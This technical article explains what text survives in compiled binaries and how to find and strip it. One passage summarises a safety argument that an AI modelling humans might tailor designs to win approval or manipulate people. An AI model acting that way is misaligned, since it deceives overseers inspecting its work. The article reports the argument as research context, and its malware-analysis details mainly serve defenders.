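# Human-readable text in compiled programs and how much of it can be removed

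## What text a compiled program contains and why anyone removes it

Programmers write most software as source code, which is text in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates that text into the numeric instructions that a processor executes. The resulting file of compiled code is called a binary, and it may be a complete program, a library, or a fragment to be combined with others. The processor needs none of the words in the source, but binaries still contain many of them, including error messages, function names, file paths from the programmer's machine and sometimes a description of every variable. Some of these words are used when the program starts or runs, while others help only the people who maintain it. Anyone removing them has to know which are which, because an operation that harmlessly shortens one file can stop another from starting.

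### From source code to a running program

The compiler turns each source file into an object file, which holds that file's machine code. When the code calls a function defined in another file, the function's address is not yet available, so the compiler leaves a gap and records a symbol. A symbol is the name of a function or variable, stored with either its address or a note that another file supplies it. The linker then joins the object files, matches each symbol that lacks an address to its definition, and fills the gaps. When a user starts the program, the loader loads it into memory with the shared libraries it depends on (files of common code that many programs use), connects them, and starts running the program.

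Linux stores object files, libraries and programs in the Executable and Linkable Format, or ELF. Xinuos' *ELF Object File Format* (2025), the draft specification, uses the term relocation for filling gaps. Each relocation entry gives a location in the code and, for a call, the number of the symbol whose address belongs there. An ELF file also describes its contents in two ways. The linker works with sections, named regions that each hold one kind of content, such as code, constants or names. The loader works with segments, larger blocks that each contain one or more sections. The table that lists the sections is required for linking but optional for running, so the loader doesn't need section names.

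Each section has a flag that shows whether it occupies memory while the program runs. The flag is set for constants and the names the loader uses, but not for debugging records or, normally, the full list of symbols. Removing text that is never loaded into memory doesn't affect the running program, unless the program reads that text from its own file on disk, as some crash reporters do.

ELF keeps symbol names in sections called string tables, separate from the symbol records, with a zero byte after each name. A record refers to its name by an offset, the number of bytes from the start of the table. In the 25-byte example in Xinuos' *String Table*, offset 7 yields "Variable" and offset 11, in the middle of that word, yields "able". A linker can thus store a name once and let any number of records point to it. The format does not guarantee this, and the example table stores "able" again at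 offset 16. Sanmillan's *Executable and Linkable Format 101. Part 2* states that a string table has exactly as many entries as its symbol table, but the specification does not require this.

Because names can share bytes in this arrangement, overwriting one can damage another. The format also permits strings that nothing refers to, so a tool that deletes a symbol's record without rebuilding the string table leaves the name readable in the file. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows object files use a string table for long section names, but Windows executables do not. The names that the Windows loader needs are separate strings, each with its own address.

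### One small program

Suppose a programmer called Maria saves the following C program as `sensor.c` in the folder `/home/maria/thermo`. The program opens a thermometer, reads one byte from it and prints the temperature in Fahrenheit.

```c
#include <stdio.h>

/* The sensor sends one byte: whole degrees Celsius. */
static int to_fahrenheit(int c)
{
    return c * 9 / 5 + 32;
}

int main(void)
{
    const char *path = "/dev/sensor0";
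    FILE *sensor = fopen(path, "r");
    if (sensor == NULL) {
        printf("cannot open %s", path);
        return 1;
    }
    int celsius = fgetc(sensor);
    puts("ready");
    printf("%d", to_fahrenheit(celsius));
    return 0;
}
```

Comments are the first text to disappear. C treats each comment as a single space, so the compiler discards it before analysing any code and it never reaches the binary. Xinuos assigns ELF's confusingly named `.comment` section to version control information, and compilers usually write their own name and version there.

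The compiled instructions refer to the local variable `celsius` by a processor register or a place in memory. Its name reaches the binary only if Maria tells the compiler to include debug information, which consists of records that map machine code back to source files, lines, variables and types. Those records would also contain the names `path`, `sensor` and `c`, the type name `FILE`, and the source file's directory, `/home/maria/thermo`, which includes her user name.

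Whether the name `to_fahrenheit` survives depends on the compiler. The keyword `static` makes the function private to its file, so no other file can refer to it by name. The compiler still normally records the name in the static symbol table, the list of symbols that the linker and debuggers use. The linker copies the entry into the finished program, which does not need the table to run. But an optimising compiler may copy the body of such a short function into `main` and produce no separate function. The table then has no entry for `to_fahrenheit`, although debug information, if Maria asked for it, would still record the name. The table also contains `main`, a name that C prescribes, and by convention the name of the source file, so `sensor.c` can survive even in a build without debug information.

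The function `puts` belongs to the C library, so its name is in the object file as an undefined symbol, meaning that its code is defined elsewhere. If Maria links to the shared version of the library, which most Linux programs use, the linker puts the name into the dynamic symbol table, which the loader uses to connect a program to its shared libraries. The linker also adds the names `fopen`, `fgetc` and `printf` to this table and records the library's file name in the program. If she instead had the linker copy the library's code into her program, the loader would not need the name `puts`, which would remain only in the static symbol table.

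The path `"/dev/sensor0"` and the message `"cannot open %s"` are string literals, which are quoted text in source code that the compiler stores as data in the binary. On Linux they go into a section of read-only constants called `.rodata`, along with `"r"`, `"ready"` and `"%d"`. The instructions refer to each literal by its address, so it needs no name. The Xinuos specification also allows the linker to merge identical strings from different object files, in sections that the compiler has marked for this. Unrelated parts of a large program may then share one stored copy, so editing a message in one place may change it in another.

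### What uses the text that survives

The effect of removing a piece of text depends on who or what reads it. Debuggers, performance profilers, crash analysers and people who study a program without its source all read debug information and the static symbol table. Stripping means deleting this material with a tool such as `strip`. It does not touch string literals, so a stripped copy of Maria's program still contains "cannot open %s".

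The linker and the loader need names to connect one file to another. An object file has to keep the symbols through which other files reach it. A finished program that uses shared libraries has to keep its dynamic symbol table, the libraries' file names and any search path for finding them. Sanmillan explains that the dynamic symbol table remains after stripping for this reason. On Linux, such a program also contains the path of its own loader, which the system reads to know what to start first.

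Some programs look up type metadata in themselves while they run. This text names and describes their types, classes, fields and methods. Maria's program has none because C gives a program no way to look up the names of its types. A Java program that reads a class name from a settings file and then creates an object of that class cannot work without this text.

The rest is the program's own output and input. It is mostly string literals, along with resources, which are data packaged with a program for display or description, such as menus, dialogs, translations, icons and version notices. The important distinction is between diagnostic text, which only informs a person, and functional text, which the program's behaviour depends on. "cannot open %s" is diagnostic, while "/dev/sensor0" is functional, because `fopen` needs that exact path to open the thermometer. The two kinds overlap even in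 a program this small. `main` also passes the path to `printf`, so the same stored bytes locate the device and appear in the error message. The `%s` in the message is an instruction to `printf`, not part of the wording. Nothing in the binary marks which bytes are diagnostic and which are functional.

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format and Apple's use Mach-O, and both have places for the same kinds of text. Microsoft's *Figure 1 Section Names*, an old list whose main entries still apply, assigns string literals to `.rdata` and notes that linkers often merge the import and export tables into other sections. Apple's system header files define a command, `LC_SYMTAB`, that locates the symbol table, and *EXTERNAL_HEADERS/mach-o/loader.h* defines a companion file type that contains only debug sections.

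| Kind of text | Linux (ELF) | Windows (PE) | Apple (Mach-O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String literals | `.rodata` | `.rdata` | `__cstring` |
| Static symbol table | `.symtab`, with names in `.strtab` | usually in a separate PDB file | the table that `LC_SYMTAB` locates |
| Names for the loader | `.dynsym`, with names in `.dynstr` | `.idata` for imports, `.edata` for exports | the same table, plus separate loader lists in newer files |
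| Debug information | sections whose names begin with `.debug` | separate PDB file | separate dSYM file |
| Resources | no standard section | `.rsrc` | usually files beside the program |

### Reasons for removing it

The most ordinary reason to remove text is to make the program smaller. Microsoft's compilers write debug information to a separate file, the program database or PDB, and Microsoft's *Symbol Files* explains that this keeps the executable small, which saves disk space and loading time. ELF similarly gives the loader its own minimal symbol table, so that a program need not carry the complete one. If size is the only concern, a developer can move the text to another file or compress it instead of deleting it. ELF allows compression of sections that do not load into memory.

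Keeping a program's workings secret requires removing more text. Microsoft says the second purpose of the separate PDB file is to let a company distribute a program without disclosing information that would help others reverse engineer it, that is, work out from the binary how the program was made. This protection lasts only as long as the PDB stays private. For companies that want to give customers some symbols, Microsoft's */PDBSTRIPPED (Strip Private Symbols)* describes a linker option that writes a second, reduced PDB. It keeps public symbols and the records that a debugger needs to retrace a chain of function calls, but leaves out types and line numbers. Sanmillan reports that some malware writers also remove symbol tables for secrecy, and that others swap the names around so that an analyst reads the wrong name on each function.

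A smaller body of text, mainly file paths, can reveal private information about developers. Even when the debug information is in a PDB, the linker normally records the PDB's location inside the program, according to Microsoft's description of the `/PDBALTPATH` option. This option substitutes another path. Microsoft presents it as a way to make the recorded path independent of the build machine and does not mention privacy, but a path on a personal computer often contains a user name and may contain the name of an unannounced project. Investigators have found such paths useful. According to Hexacorn's *Playing with Program database paths…*, many malware authors now randomise their PDB paths to escape detection rules that search for known paths.

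A different motive comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for more work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, that contains no model of human preferences or behaviour. Their main argument is that such a system's work would be easier to audit. Suppose it designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system knows little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have tailored the design to win their approval, which is then weaker evidence that the design is good. They compare this with a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of studying the subject. Their second argument is that bugs do more harm in a system that has knowledge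 of people. A faulty system could use that knowledge to manipulate them, for instance, and a reversed sign could make it pursue the opposite of human values instead of just the opposite of a puzzle's solution. They add that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video.

Kumar and Garrabrant had doubts too, and did not call any of their arguments decisive. They did not see how to make good use of a system without human models, since people would have to specify every task without the system's help in guessing what they meant. They thought that modelling humans might be the best way to achieve high performance on some tasks. They conceded that selection returns when developers keep rejecting and repairing systems that fail inspection, though they expected this pressure to be weaker. They also observed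 that even abstract puzzles reveal a little information about whoever set them.

The post never mentions source code or binaries, so training an AI on compiled programs with the human wording removed extends its argument to a new kind of data. Its point about leaks applies fairly strongly here. Even with every word removed, Maria's program still multiplies by nine, divides by five and adds thirty-two, which reveals how some people measure temperature.

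### Three tests for a removal

The first test is whether the program still links and loads. For an object file or a library, the linker must accept the altered file with the same other files as before and resolve every reference to the same definition. For a finished program or shared library, the loader must find every library and symbol that the file requires and then hand over control. On Linux the loader may not look up a function until the program first calls it, so a program with a damaged name can start normally and fail an hour later. A tester should therefore set the environment variable `LD_BIND_NOW`, which makes the loader resolve everything at the start if it has any non-empty value, even "off".

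The second test is whether the program still behaves the same. Given the same input and environment, it must write the same bytes, open the same files, send the same messages and end with the same exit code. Speed and memory addresses do not count. The output may differ only in the diagnostic text that someone set out to remove or replace. Without this exception, removing an error message would always fail the test. Even if trial runs reveal no difference, one may exist, because no set of runs covers every input. If Maria tests her program only with the thermometer plugged in, the program will never reach the line that prints "cannot open %s".

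The third test is whether a reader can still tell what the program does. The reader, a person or an AI model, has only the altered binary and the usual tools for examining binaries. The result is a matter of degree, measured by how accurately the reader can state what the program and its individual functions do, compared with an equally skilled reader who has the unaltered binary.

Test results differ between words in Maria's program. If she deletes `to_fahrenheit` from the static symbol table, the program loads and behaves as before, but a reader has to recognise the conversion from its arithmetic. If she overwrites `puts` in the names that the loader uses, the program fails the first test. If she replaces "/dev/sensor0" with twelve x's, the program loads but cannot find its thermometer. If she replaces "cannot open %s" with zero bytes, the program fails silently when the thermometer is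 missing, but its exit code is unchanged, so it passes under the exception for diagnostic text.

Which results matter depends on the reason for the removal. A company that wants to protect its methods wants its program to pass the first two tests and do poorly on the third. Compiled code used only as training data may never have to run, in which case the first two tests are unnecessary.

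## Finding the text in a binary

Before removing text from a binary, a developer needs to know what text it contains, where each piece is and what uses it. No single tool lists all of this. `strings` is the quickest tool, but it misses some text and reports some bytes that aren't text, so starting with the tables that describe the file's contents is safer.

### The inventory, step by step

Most of the commands below appear in cppcheatsheet's *Binary Tools*, a guide to the standard Linux tools. The examples use Maria's program, compiled as `sensor`.

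```
readelf -S sensor                  # 1. sections, with positions
size -A sensor                     #    and sizes
nm sensor                          # 2. static symbol table
nm -D sensor                       #    dynamic symbol table
readelf --debug-dump=info sensor   # 3. debug information
strings -a -t x sensor             # 4. strings, with offsets
readelf -p .rodata sensor          #    strings in one section
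```

The section list shows which kinds of text the file can contain. For example, if no section name begins with `.debug`, the file almost certainly has no debug information to remove.

`nm` prints one symbol per line, with a letter for its kind. `T` marks a function that other files can use, `t` a private function, and `U` an undefined symbol. Maria would see `main` with a `T`, `puts` with a `U`, and `to_fahrenheit` with a `t` if the compiler kept it as a separate function. On a stripped copy, plain `nm` reports "no symbols", but all the names the loader uses are still there, and `nm -D` lists them. `readelf -d` lists the required libraries. The better-known `ldd` also lists them, but it runs the loader on the file, which cppcheatsheet warns against for untrusted programs.

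The option `-t x` makes `strings` print each string's hexadecimal offset in the file. Comparing this offset with the section list shows which section holds the string. An answer reproduced in *meaning of a common string in executables* does this for the string "AWAVAUATUSH" in the compression program gzip. The string is at offset 6be0. The code section, `.text`, starts at offset 1b00 and is d102 bytes long, so it ends at ec02 and the string lies inside it. In memory, `.text` starts at address 401b00, which puts the string at 401b00 + 6be0 − 1b00 = 406be0. A debugger shows that a function called `inflate_dynamic` starts at that address, so the string is machine code.

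Finding out what uses a string takes the most work. A disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, shows which instruction takes the string's address and which function receives it. In Maria's program, "ready" goes only to `puts`, so it is diagnostic text, whereas "/dev/sensor0" also goes to `fopen`.

### How `strings` works and where it goes wrong

According to its manual page, *strings(1)*, the GNU `strings` tool usually found on Linux prints every run of at least four printable characters that is followed by an unprintable one. Spaces and tabs count as printable, but a line break ends the run. The option `-n` changes the minimum length. Some copies scan only the parts of the file that load into memory, and `-a` makes them scan the whole file.

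The tool checks only byte values, so it also prints machine code that happens to consist of printable bytes. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, the bytes 41 and 57 form an instruction that saves a register called r15, but they are also the codes for the letters A and W. Many functions begin by saving several registers in a row, which produces strings like the one in gzip. Hexacorn's *UVWATAUAVAWH* reports that a string of this kind was the most common one in the program, library and driver files of one 64-bit Windows system. That string is twelve characters long, so a slightly higher minimum length would not have excluded it.

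The tool also misses real text. Windows programs store much of their text in UTF-16, which uses two bytes for most characters. In English text every second byte is zero, so the default scan never finds four printable bytes in a row. A second scan with `-e l` finds these strings. Getreu's *forensic tool development with rust* presented a replacement called Stringsext because GNU's version failed to find Cyrillic, Chinese and other scripts in multi-byte encodings. GNU now documents an option for one such encoding, UTF-8, but it is off by default.

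The scan skips text shorter than its minimum length, such as "r" and "%d" in Maria's program, though `readelf -p` shows both. Text in compressed sections is unreadable until a tool decompresses it, which `readelf` does for debug information and `strings` does not. Encryption hides text more thoroughly. *GoStringUngarbler* (Dong, 2025) describes malware written in the Go language whose developers had used a tool called garble to encrypt the strings and scramble the function names.

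### A stripped program, line by line

BUILDSI's *Finding Mangled Strings* (2022) gives the source code of a small C++ program that only prints "Honk!", the commands that built and stripped it, and the 43 lines that `strings` printed for the stripped binary.

| Lines in the listing | Section | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| `/lib64/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2` | `.interp` | path of the loader |
| `libc.so.6` | `.dynstr` | file name of the C library |
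| `puts`, `__stack_chk_fail`, `__cxa_finalize`, `__libc_start_main` | `.dynstr` | functions imported from that library |
| `GLIBC_2.4`, `GLIBC_2.2.5` | `.dynstr` | library versions that the program requires |
| `__gmon_start__` and two names beginning with `_ITM_` | `.dynstr` | optional functions, which may be missing |
| `5z`, `=1`, `AWAVI`, `AUATL`, `[]A\A]A^A_` | code sections | machine instructions |
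| `Honk!` | `.rodata` | the message |
| `;*3$"` | `.eh_frame` | part of a record for retracing function calls |
| `GCC: (Ubuntu 7.5.0-3ubuntu1~18.04) 7.5.0` | `.comment` | the compiler's name and version |
| 24 names from `.shstrtab` to `.bss` | `.shstrtab` | names of sections |

The programmer chose the wording of only one of the 43 lines, "Honk!". The source code prints it with `printf`, but the compiler substituted the simpler `puts`, so the name `printf` is absent. The class names `Car` and `RedCar` are also absent, because stripping deleted the symbols and the build option `-fno-rtti` left out C++'s type metadata. The lines `5z` and `=1` look too short for a four-character minimum, but each probably ends in a tab and a space that the web page does not show.

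Overwriting every line of this listing with zeros would break the program, because five of the lines are instructions and eleven are names or versions that the loader reads.

### Text inside instructions

Clearing `.rodata` does not remove every string literal, because a compiler can store a short one as a number in the code. Suppose Maria adds a warning with the word "overheat". In the ASCII character code its eight letters have the values 111, 118, 101, 114, 104, 101, 97 and 116. Each value fits in one byte, so all eight fit in a 64-bit number. Intel and AMD processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so the first letter becomes the lowest byte:

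111 + 118×256 + 101×256² + 114×256³ + 104×256⁴ + 101×256⁵ + 97×256⁶ + 116×256⁷ = 8,386,095,480,410,830,447

In hexadecimal this is 746165687265766F, where each pair of digits is one letter of "overheat", in reverse order. One instruction can put the number into a register, and the next can write it to memory, where the bytes spell "overheat".

How the programmer declares the text can determine where the compiler puts it. zakuarbor's *An Uninteresting Glance At Strings* (2023) compares two ways of declaring "some string" in C. When the program declared a pointer to the text, as Maria's does for `path`, the compiler put the text in `.rodata`. When it declared an array, the text was not in `.rodata`. The code instead contained it as two numbers, 8247343400600039283 for "some str" and 6778473 for "ing". The compiler developers intend this behaviour. LLVM's *memcpy-from-string.ll*, an automated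 test for a widely used set of compiler components, checks that copying a short string produces instructions that contain the text.

Comparing input with a fixed text has the same effect. In *Clever memory tricks*, Godbolt (2025) compiled functions that make such comparisons. The compiler Clang turned "ABCDEFGH" into one 64-bit number. For "ABCDEFG" it used two overlapping numbers, "ABCD" and "DEFG", so searching the file for "ABCDEFG" finds nothing.

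A scan of the whole file can still find such text in programs for Intel and AMD processors, because the bytes of the number are stored in reading order. "overheat" would often appear as "overheatH", since the next instruction commonly starts with the byte for H. The scan would miss "ing" because three letters are below the minimum length. On 64-bit ARM processors, a compiler may build the same number from four instructions that hold two letters each. The bits of the letters do not line up with whole bytes in these instructions, so the scan does not find the word.

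### What FLOSS finds

Malware writers deliberately hide text in instructions. The security company Mandiant wrote the *FLARE Obfuscated String Solver*, or FLOSS, to recover it. FLOSS sorts text into four classes. One class is static strings, which are stored verbatim in ASCII or UTF-16. A plain scan finds these if the user asks for both encodings.

Stack strings become text only when the running program assembles them on the stack, its working memory for function calls. The array in zakuarbor's experiment is a harmless example, but malware typically places one character at a time, so instruction bytes separate the letters and `strings` finds nothing. Mertens recovered a web address stored this way by hand, by searching the disassembled code for instructions that store a single byte and printing those bytes in order.

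Tight strings are encoded stack strings that a short loop decodes in place. Decoded strings are encoded data that a separate function turns into text. A plain scan finds neither, because the file doesn't contain the readable text. FLOSS finds the code that probably does the decoding, simulates running it, and reads the result from the simulated memory. In *FLOSS Version 2.0*, Ballenthin, Raabe and Stancill (2022) ran the tool on a malware sample from which earlier versions had decoded nothing, and it found 55 tight and 53 decoded strings. One was "InternetReadFile", the name of a Windows function that the malware looks up while running.

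FLOSS has limits too. In *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification in the Era of LLMs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used strings to sort malware into families. For some heavily disguised families, adding strings captured while the malware ran improved accuracy by up to 400 per cent over FLOSS alone. Developers who clean their own programs rarely encounter encoded text, but they do encounter stack strings, which ordinary compilers produce on their own.

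### Measuring how much text there is

The amount of text in a binary depends on the unit of measurement. For example, one program might contain 50 error messages of five words each, another 30 long C++ function names, and a third 200 short names such as `read_file`.

| Program | Bytes | Distinct strings | Words of natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 1,500 | 50 | 250 |
| Long C++ names | 3,000 | 30 | 0 |
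| Short names | 2,000 | 200 | 0, or 400 if `read_file` counts as two words |

A different program ranks first under each measure, and splitting names at underscores changes the ranking by words again. Bytes are the right unit for making a file smaller. Words are better suited to hiding how a program works or limiting what an AI learns about people, but counting them requires a rule for what qualifies as a word.

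String counts depend heavily on such rules. FLOSS extracted an average of 377,034 strings from each malware family that Chen and colleagues studied, or about 7,500 per sample. Removing strings that also occurred in other families reduced the average to 334,116. The researchers then used the language model GPT-3.5 to identify strings with any meaning, and found that in most samples few strings under 13 characters had any. They therefore set a minimum length of 13, which cut the average to 33,782. The rule suited their purpose, but in Maria's program it would keep "cannot open %s" and discard "ready" and "/dev/sensor0".

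The programming language also affects the count. C marks the end of each string with a zero byte, while Go and Rust store each string's position and length separately and place the texts one after another with nothing between them. Even a Go program that only prints "Hello world!" contains over 1,500 strings, according to NCC Group's *tool release ghostrings*, and a typical scanner may report tens of thousands of characters as a single string. Lodge (2026), in *Decoding Rust strings*, separated the strings of a Rust program by searching another section, `.data.rel.ro`, for addresses that point into `.rodata` and treating the number after each address as the string's length.

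Measurements of real programs mostly give bytes per section. The *User Documentation* for Bloaty, a tool that shows what takes up space in a binary, gives results for Bloaty's own 29.5 MiB binary. The names and other text used by debug information, in `.debug_str`, make up 12.8 per cent of the file, and the names in the static symbol table make up another 1.6 per cent. `.rodata` makes up 9.7 per cent, but much of that is probably not text, because one group of data called `insns`, apparently tables of processor instructions, is half as large as the whole section.

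These shares vary between builds of the same program. `.debug_str` accounts for 15.5 per cent of the file in an older copy of Bloaty's documentation and 11.6 per cent in yizhang82.dev's *Bloaty*. The shares also depend on what else is in the file. About 80 per cent of the build in the current documentation never loads into memory, and stripping would delete nearly all of that. `.rodata` would then rise from 9.7 per cent of the file to about half, although its size would not change. All three results describe one program with full debug information, so they do not give a typical share for other software. None separates sentences from names and numbers.

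## Removing debug information and source paths

Debug information is often the largest body of names in an unstripped binary. In the Bloaty build described above, it takes up eight times as much space as the names in the static symbol table. It is also the easiest text to remove, because almost no program reads its own debug information. Source paths are harder to remove, because compilers also copy them into data that `strip` does not remove.

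### What debug information records

Compilers for Linux and Apple systems write debug information in a format called DWARF. Version 5 dates from 2017, and the DWARF Committee (2026) still marked version 6 as a working draft in April. DWARF describes a program as a tree of entries, with one entry at the top for each compiled source file. Below it are entries for functions and types, and below each function are its parameters and variables. If Maria compiles her program with the option `-g`, the tree looks roughly like this:

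```
source file    sensor.c
  directory    /home/maria/thermo
  producer     GNU C17 14.2.0 -mtune=generic -march=x86-64 -g
  function     to_fahrenheit   line 4,  returns int
    parameter  c               line 4,  int
  function     main            line 9,  returns int
    variable   path            line 11, pointer to const char
    variable   sensor          line 12, pointer to FILE
    variable   celsius         line 17, int
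  type         FILE            another name for struct _IO_FILE
```

Maria did not write all of this text. `FILE` comes from the C library's header files, so the compiler also records the names of its fields, such as `_IO_read_ptr`. The directory is where the compile command ran, according to the DWARF Committee's *DWARF 5 Errata and Clarifications*.

The "producer" line names the compiler and its version. *Debugging Options*, in the manual for GCC, the most common Linux compiler, describes a switch that adds to this line any compiler options that may affect the generated code. Current versions of GCC turn the switch on by default. In Debian's *dw5.W*, the line identifies an experimental compiler version dated 18 February 2017 and shows that the programmer asked for optimisation level 2.

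On Windows, nearly all of this information is in a separate PDB file, and the program contains only a short record that points to it. The record consists of the letters "RSDS", a 16-byte identifier, a 4-byte revision counter, and the path of the PDB file followed by a zero byte (Miller, 2019, *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*). A debugger uses the path to find the PDB file and the identifier to check that the file belongs to this build. The path may be only a file name, such as `sensor.pdb`, or a full path with the drive letter and every folder.

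### What each level of `strip` removes

The GNU *strip(1)* manual page documents four levels of removal. The tool overwrites the file by default, so a developer who may need the removed text later has to copy the file first or give a different output name with `-o`.

| Option | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| `--strip-debug` | debug information, and source file names in the static symbol table | function and variable names in the static symbol table |
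| `--strip-unneeded` | the same, plus every symbol that relocation does not need | in an object file, the names needed for linking; in a finished program, usually no static symbols |
| `--strip-all` (the default) | debug information and the whole static symbol table | section names |
| `--strip-section-headers` | the same, plus the table that lists the sections | the segments that the loader uses |

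All four levels leave string literals and the dynamic symbol table in place. For Maria's finished program, the second and third levels produce almost the same result. The fourth also passes the first test, but it makes the file awkward to examine with `readelf` or a debugger. It is also unsuitable for object files, because the linker needs their section list.

Stripping also leaves the compiler's name and version in `.comment`, as the "Honk!" listing showed. The command `strip -R .comment sensor` deletes that section, which is safe because the section never loads into memory. GNU warns that removing the wrong section can make a file unusable. GCC's `-fno-ident` option stops the compiler from writing the note, but the linker also adds small start-up files from the system, which can contain their own notes. Windows programs can contain a similar record called the Rich header, which identifies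 the build tools by number. Miller describes peupdate, a tool that deletes this header, clears the PDB path and recalculates the file's checksum.

### Keeping the text in a separate file

A developer can ship a program without debug information and still keep that information for later use. GNU recommends a procedure that, with small changes, looks like this for Maria's program:

```
objcopy --only-keep-debug sensor sensor.debug
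strip --strip-all sensor
objcopy --add-gnu-debuglink=sensor.debug sensor
```

The first command copies the debug information and symbols into a new file, without the code and data. The new file keeps the headers of the emptied sections, including their sizes, so that a debugger can match addresses in the two files. The second command strips the program, and the third adds a small section to it with the debug file's name and checksum. Maria gives users only `sensor` and keeps `sensor.debug`.

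The third command adds text to the program, the name `sensor.debug`. Maria can skip this command if her linker writes a build identifier, as the linkers of most Linux distributions do. The identifier is a number, usually 20 bytes long, that the linker computes from the contents of the finished file. The first command copies it into the debug file, and `strip` leaves it in the program. A debugger can then look for a debug file with the same number in a standard folder or on a server.

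The build identifier contains no readable words, but it can depend on text that the developer later removes. The linker normally computes it before stripping, when the debug information still contains the path of the source directory. Two people who compile the same source in different directories may therefore get different identifiers, even if their stripped programs are otherwise identical.

### Paths that survive stripping

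C provides a macro, `__FILE__`, that the compiler replaces with the name of the current source file as a string literal. Programmers often use it indirectly, through `assert`, which stops the program if a condition is false. Suppose Maria adds this line after reading the sensor:

```c
assert(celsius >= 0);
```

If the sensor returns nothing, the program stops and prints the file name, line number, function name and condition. The compiler stores all the words for this message in `.rodata`. The condition includes the name of the local variable `celsius`, so that name is in the binary even without debug information.

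How much of the path appears depends on how Maria runs the compiler. If she types `gcc sensor.c`, `__FILE__` becomes "sensor.c". McRae, an Arch Linux developer, points out that build tools such as CMake give the compiler the full path. The program then contains "/home/maria/thermo/sensor.c", including Maria's user name, and `strip` cannot remove the path with any option. Compiling with `NDEBUG` defined removes the assertions and their text, but then a faulty sensor would no longer stop the program.

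Rust programs contain similar paths because a Rust program that detects a bug usually "panics", meaning it stops and prints the source file and line. According to Rust's *remap-path-scope*, the paths in these messages come from the macro `file!()`, Rust's equivalent of `__FILE__`. The paths can reveal a user name even if the programmer's own code contains no full paths, because Cargo, Rust's build tool, normally keeps downloaded packages in the user's home folder, and many of those packages can panic.

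Go programs store source paths in a table they use to print the sequence of function calls after a crash. The table also contains function names. Ordinary stripping cannot remove it because the program loads it into memory. Go programs also contain a build record with the project's module path, the versions of the packages it uses and often the exact revision of the source. The module path is often a web address that includes a person's or company's name.

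### Rewriting paths during compilation

The safest time to change these paths is during compilation, before they reach the binary. In C, Maria can add the option `-ffile-prefix-map=/home/maria/thermo=.`, which replaces `/home/maria/thermo` with `.` at the start of each path, so the message contains "./sensor.c".

| Tool | Option | Which paths it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, Clang | `-fdebug-prefix-map` | debug information | all GCC versions; Clang 3.8 and later |
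| GCC, Clang | `-fmacro-prefix-map` | `__FILE__` and similar macros | GCC 8, Clang 10 and later |
| GCC, Clang | `-ffile-prefix-map` | both of the above | GCC 8, Clang 10 and later |
| Rust compiler | `--remap-path-prefix` | all output, unless another option narrows it | stable |
| Cargo | `trim-paths` | paths in build output, with replacements chosen automatically | unstable in August 2026 |
| Go | `-trimpath` | source paths throughout the program | stable since Go 1.13, off by default |

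The version numbers for C come from *Build path*, a guide by Reproducible Builds, a project to make the same source code produce identical binaries on any computer. That aim, more than privacy, led to most of these options. For years GCC could rewrite paths only in debug information. *Ability to remap file names in __FILE__, etc* (Kolpackov, 2017) proposed the two options that extend the rewriting to macros.

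The rewriting option itself contains the path it is supposed to remove, so "/home/maria/thermo" would be back in the file if the compiler recorded the option in the debug information. A comment in Debian's copy of the GCC source file *file-prefix-map.cc* therefore reminds developers to leave such options out of the producer line. Jia (2016), in *-fdebug-prefix-map doesn't affect gcc command line switches in DWARF DW_AT_producer*, reported the related problem that GCC did not rewrite paths in the other options it recorded. According to Reproducible Builds, some packages also save their own compile options in their output, and the compiler cannot prevent that. A developer should therefore search the finished file for the user name and the project folder, whatever options the build used.

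Matching can also fail when one folder has two names, for example because of a symbolic link. MaskRay's *DWARF in reproducible builds* describes a GCC option, `-fcanon-prefix-map`, that resolves a path to its real location before comparing it. It also describes Clang's `-fdebug-compilation-dir=.`, which replaces the recorded directory with a dot. The DWARF Committee discourages relative directories in general, because a debugger resolves them relative to the program's location and may look for the source in the wrong place.

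The Rust compiler's own option for replacing paths is ready for ordinary use, although Urgau's *Auto merge of #155307* describes its rewriting as a "best effort". The programmer has to list every folder to replace. Cargo's `trim-paths` setting would do this automatically, but in August 2026 it still required an experimental version of Cargo, according to Urgau's *Rollup merge of #160869*. The code behind the setting, Rust's *trim_paths.rs*, replaces the project's own folder with a dot and gives downloaded packages neutral paths that begin with `/cargo/registry`. If the build includes debug information, Cargo also writes a separate file that lists the original paths, so that a debugger can reverse the change. Like a PDB, that file must stay private.

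All these options replace only the beginning of a path. If Maria keeps her code in `src/unannounced_product/sensor.c`, that part remains. A Go program built with `-trimpath` also keeps its module path. To remove such names, a developer has to rename the files or leave the location out of the message. In C, a developer can redefine `__FILE__` as an empty string, but error messages then no longer show where the error occurred.

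### What such paths have revealed

Most of the evidence comes from malware, because investigators have a strong reason to collect its paths. Miller, who worked at the security company FireEye, searched more than ten million files for PDB paths containing telling words. Malware writers often named their projects after what the software did, using words such as "backdoor", "keylogger" and "dropper". One program that posed as software from the computer maker Asus had been built from a project called "AsusShellCode". Even state-sponsored groups leaked paths by mistake, though one group had leaked hundreds and another none.

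Miller found paths about 5 per cent of the time in a survey of about 2,200 named malware families and a couple of million other files. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary software, whose developers have less reason to hide.

Miller reports that leaked paths helped FireEye confirm the identities of individual attackers and of security testers who imitate attackers. He does not say how many people were identified or how much the paths contributed. In *PE files and debug info*, Stevens (2017) says he used the user names in such paths to track malware. Other user names are too generic to help, such as "Administrator", the most common one in Hexacorn's malware collection in 2013. A path can also be false, since a developer can write any text there, including another group's name.

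In a follow-up study, *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, Berninger (2019) tested whether paths alone could separate malware from harmless software, using about 50,000 files with distinct paths from a collection of over 200,000. A statistical model trained on the folder names classified 87 per cent of files correctly and found 89 per cent of the malware, but at most half of the files it flagged were malware. Calling every file harmless would have been right at least as often, because the model wrongly flagged at least as many harmless files as it caught malicious ones. Individual names were more useful as clues. For example, 89 per cent of the files whose path contained "WindowsApplication1", a default project name, were malware.

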